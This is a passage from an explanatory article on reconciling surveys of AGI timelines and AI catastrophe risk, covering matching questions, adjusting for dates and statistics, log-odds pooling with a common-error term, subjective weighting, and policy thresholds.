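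| LEAP, Apr–May 2026 | Superforecasters | Most panelists agree AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median | 2047 |
| Summit, Feb 2026 | 59 attendees | Machines can do over 90% of 2025's jobs | None | Median of 50% years | 2033 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 site users | One system passes a set of tests, including robotics | None | Community forecast | 2032 |
| XPT, Oct 2022 | Superforecasters | One system passes four tests, none in robotics | None | Median | 2060 |
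| XPT, Oct 2022 | Experts | One system passes four tests, none in robotics | None | Median | 2046 |

The XPT rows are too old to compare with the others without an adjustment. When the tournament closed in October 2022, Metaculus users expected their harder AGI milestone in 2040. By July 2026, they expected it in October 2032. Their forecast moved about two years earlier for each year that passed.

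The surveys on catastrophe differ even more in what they cover.

| Survey and date | Group | Event | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, Dec 2024 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 10% | 18.3% |
| Summit, Feb 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34.1% |
| XPT, Oct 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | |
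| XPT, Oct 2022 | AI experts | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% | |
| XPT, Oct 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | |
| XPT, Oct 2022 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% | |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | Experts, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% | |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | Experts, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 10% | |

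The XPT medians come from the original report, which the Forecasting Research Institute released with *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. That report also gives medians for extinction from any cause, 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Writers summarising the tournament sometimes quote these as forecasts about AI, which makes the forecast risk from AI look roughly two or three times as high. The LEAP figures are from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

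MIT FutureTech's Delphi study of 272 specialists doesn't fit in the table because it has no single probability. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

### Matching the questions before comparing the groups

A forecaster can compare two surveys in four steps:

1. **Match the event, the deadline and any condition.** If no conversion is possible, check whether one event includes the other, since the broader event must be at least as likely.
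2. **Match the statistic.** Compare medians with medians and means with means.
3. **Allow for the survey date.** The best evidence of change comes from people who answered the same question twice.
4. **Attribute only the remainder to the groups.**

The usual way to convert a deadline is to assume that the risk is the same every year. A probability $p$ over $T$ years then becomes

$$1-(1-p)^{S/T}$$

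over $S$ years. A 10% risk over 100 years, for example, becomes 7.6% over 75 years. The assumption can be wrong. If AI progress is rapid, LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% by 2100 and 5% by 2050. A constant yearly risk would give only 3.4% by 2050, so they expect more of the danger to come early.

LEAP asked some of its panelists the same question twice. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology comparable to electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among panelists who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Changes in the panel's membership can't explain these increases, though they might explain a difference between two rounds of ESPAI.

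A journalist could compare ESPAI's median of 10% with the summit survey's mean of 34.1% and report a gap of 24 points. The table applies the steps to these two surveys one at a time.

| After this adjustment | ESPAI | Summit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: headline figures | 10% (median) | 34.1% (mean) | 24.1 points |
| Count only catastrophes caused by AI | 10% | 31.1% | 21.1 points |
| Use similar deadlines | 10% | 31.1% | 21.1 points |
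| Use means for both | 16.3% | 31.1% | 14.8 points |
| Use the same survey date | 18.4% | 31.1% | 12.7 points |

**Cause.** The summit question didn't mention AI, so its answers also cover nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause. The table subtracts 3 points for the non-AI causes. This is an assumption, based on the XPT experts, whose median for extinction from any cause is 3 points higher than their median for extinction from AI.

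**Deadline.** ESPAI's general question has no deadline, while the summit's question ends in 2100. In the 2023 ESPAI, a 100-year limit lowered the mean by about a ninth and left the median unchanged. The deadline therefore doesn't affect the table until the next row, where means replace the headline figures.

ESPAI's mean in 2024 was 18.3%, or 16.3% after adjusting for the same deadline effect. Using means for both surveys narrows the gap more than any other step.

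**Date.** The summit survey took place 14 months after ESPAI. ESPAI's mean had risen by 2.1 points in the 14 months before ESPAI, so the table adds another 2.1 points to cover the gap between the surveys. Selection could account for some of the earlier rise, which would make this correction too large.

About half of the headline gap disappears. The ratio of the summit figure's odds to ESPAI's falls from 4.7 to 2. The remaining gap of 12.7 points is too large to be sampling noise, because the summit answers had a standard deviation of 24.2 points, which for 59 people gives a margin of error of about 6 points.

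Most of the remaining difference probably comes from who answered. Most people who attend a summit on existential security already take the danger seriously, as its organisers acknowledge. One attendee also complained that the invitations favoured people with similar views and that the organisers had circulated essays promoting some of those views before the poll. Wording may also explain some of the difference. The ESPAI question specified disempowerment as permanent and severe as extinction, whereas the summit question used the phrase "permanent human disempowerment" without specifying how severe. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

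Matching can also widen a gap. LEAP's experts put AGI at 2050 and the summit attendees put it at 2033, an apparent gap of 17 years. But LEAP's date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and without that condition it is about 2057. LEAP's definition also covers only non-physical work, while the summit's includes builders and barbers. Several attendees said that physical jobs had made their dates later, one of them by one to three years. Their dates would probably be earlier on LEAP's definition, before counting any delay from its stricter standard of performance. The statistics already match and the surveys were only months apart, so the groups disagree by more than the published dates suggest.

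The XPT and LEAP figures for a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity are easier to reconcile because the event and deadline are the same. LEAP's experts gave 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If each expert's overall forecast lies between their own answers for the two scenarios, the median overall forecast must lie between 2% and 10%. That range is below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022, even though AI has since advanced faster than they expected. The most likely reason is that the two groups have different members, since LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists.

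### Twenty-four risks and one probability

The Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is the hardest to compare. Its specialists judged that 18 of 24 risks each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. MIT FutureTech (2026) gives a five-year horizon, and the study took place in late 2025, so these forecasts run to about the end of 2030.

If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

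$$1-0.9^{18}\approx 85\%.$$

If they all described the same possible event, it would be 10%. MIT FutureTech warns against combining them because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For example, a cyberattack that uses dangerous AI capabilities during a race between companies could count under three categories.

LEAP provides a rough check. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause a single event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a 25% chance that, if this happens, it happens by 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. Most events that the Delphi study would count as catastrophes would also meet LEAP's definition, so the two results can agree only if the 18 risks overlap almost completely or the conditions differ.

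The Delphi specialists assumed that nobody takes further action, whereas LEAP's panelists could allow for new laws and better safeguards. When the specialists instead assumed reasonable, cost-effective measures, only five risks stayed above 10%. A forecaster who didn't compare these assumptions might conclude that risk specialists are far more worried than LEAP's experts, when much of the gap may come from the assumptions themselves.

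### What four months of argument changed

Groups might disagree only because they haven't heard each other's reasons. The XPT's organisers tested this by having superforecasters and experts work in teams from June to October 2022. Participants forecast alone, then revised their forecasts through several stages of discussion. The organisers paid prizes for persuasive written arguments. Since nobody could check a forecast for 2100, they used "reciprocal scoring" on long-run questions, which rewards participants for accurately predicting other skilled forecasters' answers.

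The groups barely converged after months of debate, and the AI experts' median odds of extinction from AI were still about eight times the superforecasters'. Hadshar's figures show that opinion within each group did change.

| Question | Change in superforecasters' standard deviation | Change in AI experts' standard deviation | AI experts answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | −38% | +35% | 9 |
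| Whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists | −42% | +207% | 5 |

With so few AI experts, one person's change of mind could have caused either increase. The superforecasters' convergence is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that they became more accurate. A forecaster should count their final answers as fewer independent opinions than their answers before the debate.

Participants who expected AI sooner pointed to recent progress and to scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI systems as developers use more data and computing power. Those who expected it later replied that this gave too much weight to a few years of rapid progress. They thought that training data might run out, that the last steps to general intelligence might be the hardest, and that forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record. Both sides cited some of the same possibilities, such as war, which could start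 an AI arms race or interrupt research.

LEAP's optimists and pessimists were similarly divided about catastrophe. They agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether harm would ever reach 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first. They also disagreed about what counts as an AI risk. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in other dangers that hardly any catastrophe would happen without it, while others saw nuclear war and pandemics as substantial risks separate from AI. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

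The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up study into the causes of the disagreement. Its 22 participants were split into a "concerned" group of AI specialists and a "skeptical" group of mostly superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the skeptics put it at 0.12%, and again neither group changed its forecast much.

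The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. The institute found little evidence that the two sides misunderstood each other or expected different things in the next few years. They differed more about the long run and in their general outlook. But they nearly agreed on the chance that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, which the skeptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Severe harm included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon the harm could come and how severe it could be.

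The XPT also shows how much an apparent gap between groups depends on the question. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, and AI experts gave 46%, which is 1.2 apart in log-odds. After the tournament, the organisers asked a larger number of participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, which they defined as either cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or a comparable transformation. Superforecasters gave 13% and AI experts 20%, a gap of only 0.5, so either question alone would give a forecaster a misleading idea of how far apart the groups are. The superforecasters' own answers are also hard to reconcile, because they gave a lower probability for the later deadline. Hadshar notes that participants weren't paid for accuracy in the later survey and didn't discuss it.

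### A model with an error common to all surveys

Once the questions match as closely as possible, a forecaster who wants one probability can treat the surveys much like individual respondents. Let $y_j$ be the result of survey $j$. A simple model in log-odds is

$$\ln\frac{y_j}{1-y_j}=\theta+b+u_j+e_j,$$

where $\theta$ is the log-odds that a careful judge with all the evidence would give, $b$ is the error common to all surveys, $u_j$ is the error of one survey, including its choice of respondents and wording, and $e_j$ is sampling noise.

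Suppose three surveys give probabilities of 10%, 25% and 1% for the same event. Their log-odds are −2.20, −1.10 and −4.60. The average is −2.63, which corresponds to a probability of 6.7%.

Two things make that figure uncertain. The three log-odds have a variance of 3.20, which reflects both $u_j$ and $e_j$. The variance of their average is a third of this, or 1.07. The results can't reveal the size of the common error $b$, so the forecaster has to assume one. A standard deviation of 1 means that all the surveys could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 2.7 in odds. It adds 1 to the variance:

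$$v=\frac{3.20}{3}+1\approx 2.07.$$

If the uncertainty in $\theta$ follows a normal distribution, its middle 95% runs from 0.4% to 55%. To get one probability, the forecaster averages over this whole range, giving each possible value its due weight. A standard approximation divides the mean log-odds $\bar\ell$ by a factor that grows with the variance:

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\approx\frac{\bar\ell}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}=\frac{-2.63}{1.35}\approx-1.95.$$

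This gives about 12%, nearly twice the 6.7%.

More uncertainty raises a small probability because small probabilities have more room to rise than to fall. If the true log-odds are 1.5 above −2.63, the probability is 24%, and if they are 1.5 below, it is 1.6%. The average of these two probabilities is 13%, even though the average of the log-odds is still −2.63. Above 50%, more uncertainty lowers the probability, so in this model uncertainty always moves the forecast towards 50%.

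The plain average of 10%, 25% and 1% is also 12%, but that is a coincidence, because the result depends on the assumed common error and the plain average doesn't.

| Assumed standard deviation of common error | No outside evidence | Outside evidence centred on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 12% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 18% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 23% | 3.8% |

Oddly, the less a forecaster trusts the surveys, the closer the forecast in the middle column gets to 50%, even for human extinction. This happens because the calculation starts by treating every value of $\theta$ as equally plausible. A forecaster who distrusted all surveys would normally rely on other evidence, such as how often earlier technologies caused disasters.

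The last column adds such evidence as a prior, a distribution for $\theta$ that comes from outside the surveys. If the prior has mean $m_0$ and variance $\tau^2$, the combined log-odds have mean and variance

$$m=\frac{m_0/\tau^2+\bar\ell/v}{1/\tau^2+1/v},\qquad V=\frac{1}{1/\tau^2+1/v}.$$

The table uses a prior centred on 1% with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. With a common error of 1, $m$ is −3.57 and $V$ is 1.08, and averaging over the remaining uncertainty gives a forecast of 4.8%. A larger common error now lowers the forecast, because it shifts weight from the surveys to the prior. With the same common error of 1 but a prior centred on 10%, the forecast would be about 12%. The forecaster has to defend both the prior and the size of the common error, because neither can be obtained from surveys.

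The variance between surveys is poorly known. It is estimated at 3.20, but with only three results and normally distributed errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to about 126. The model is therefore more useful for showing how the forecast responds to different assumptions than for producing a precise number.

Sample size hardly matters at this stage. Even with the summit survey's 59 answers, sampling noise adds a variance of only about 0.02 to the log-odds of the mean, compared with 3.20, so it would be a mistake to give ESPAI 25 times the summit's weight because it had about 25 times as many respondents.

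Adding a source that agrees with the existing ones can make a forecast falsely precise. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI models ESPAI's general question. Their answers averaged 10.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, compared with 23.0 for the 1,321 researchers who answered in 2023. The models probably learned from many of the same texts, some of which report ESPAI's results, so their agreement is weak evidence about the risk. If a forecaster added 10% to the three hypothetical surveys as a fourth result, the variance of the average would fall from 1.07 to 0.54 without any new evidence about AI.

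### Weights chosen by judgement

The model gives every survey equal weight. Epoch AI instead used subjective weights in a review of AGI timelines, with forecasts mostly from 2022. Staff members weighted each forecaster or group by how likely they thought it was to be well calibrated on this problem. Epoch AI averaged the staff members' weights and pooled the forecasts using the weighted geometric mean of odds.

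| Forecast | Weight | Chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 0.40 | 60% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher | 0.17 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk | 0.12 | 44% |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 0.08 | 40% |
| **Pooled** | | **57%** |

Eight Samotsvety forecasters received five times the weight of ESPAI's 738 researchers, but this had little effect on the result because the forecasts were fairly close together. Equal weights would give 53%.

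Weights matter much more when forecasts are far apart. Epoch AI also reviewed five mathematical models, whose probabilities for 2050 ranged from 8% to 47%, and pooled them by a weighted arithmetic mean. Three staff members each supplied weights, which gave pooled probabilities of 26%, 38% and 41%. For 2100, their weights gave 46% to 69%. Epoch AI warns that the pooled dates are sensitive to the weights and even more so to the pooling method.

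The three hypothetical surveys are also far apart. Their log-odds average is 6.7% with equal weights. It rises to 9.6% if the survey with the 25% estimate gets half the weight and the others get a quarter each, and falls to 4.2% if the survey with the 1% estimate gets half instead.

Subjective weights let a forecaster use knowledge that formulas leave out, such as how carefully a group considered the question. They also make it easy to favour answers the forecaster already likes. Track records do little to prevent this, because accuracy on short-range questions hasn't shown who is right about long-run risk. Weighting each source also doesn't correct for overlap between sources. Cotra is one of the forecasters in the table and also wrote one of the five models, and Karnofsky drew on several of the same models. Combining the table with the models would count some evidence twice, which is one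 reason to keep them separate, as Epoch AI did.

### Separate forecasts or one number

There is a good case for publishing each group's forecast without pooling them. A pooled forecast of 6.7% matches none of the three hypothetical groups' forecasts, and it hides that one group's estimate of the risk is 25 times another's. It also depends on which surveys exist. If the organisers of another summit for worried specialists published a poll, the average would rise, though nothing about AI had changed. With separate forecasts, readers can apply their own weights or ask why the groups differ.

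Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that structured disagreement is more useful to policymakers than consensus, and that policymakers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values. They add that different definitions explain only part of the disagreement about AGI, because people with the same training and data, working in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions.

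A ministry that refuses to combine the groups' forecasts must still eventually decide whether to act, and in deciding it implicitly gives the groups weights. Suppose a safety programme costs 2 units and would halve the chance of an outcome that costs 100. The programme is worth paying for if the probability of that outcome would otherwise exceed 4%. The group that says 1% would reject the programme, and the groups that say 10% and 25% would accept it.

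But the ministry doesn't always need a single number. If the programme costs 0.4 units, the threshold is 0.8% and all three groups' estimates justify it. If it costs 15, the threshold is 30% and none of them does. Pooling affects the decision only when the threshold falls between the groups' estimates, and then the choice of pooled figure can matter too. At a cost of 5 units, the threshold is 10%, so the log-odds average of 6.7% would count against the programme, while the 12% that allows for uncertainty would favour it. If the ministry accepts the assumptions behind the 12%, that is the appropriate figure, because the expected saving is proportional to the probability.

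The forecaster can therefore publish the group forecasts first, followed by a pooled figure with its weights, its assumed common error and any prior. A ministry that rejects any of these inputs can redo the calculation. The ministry will also need an estimate of how much the programme would reduce the risk, which most surveys don't ask about. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how their answers would change under different policies. The Delphi study comes closest to this with its two scenarios. The number of risks above 10% falls from 18 in one scenario to five in the other, but this doesn't show how much the probability of any one catastrophe would fall.
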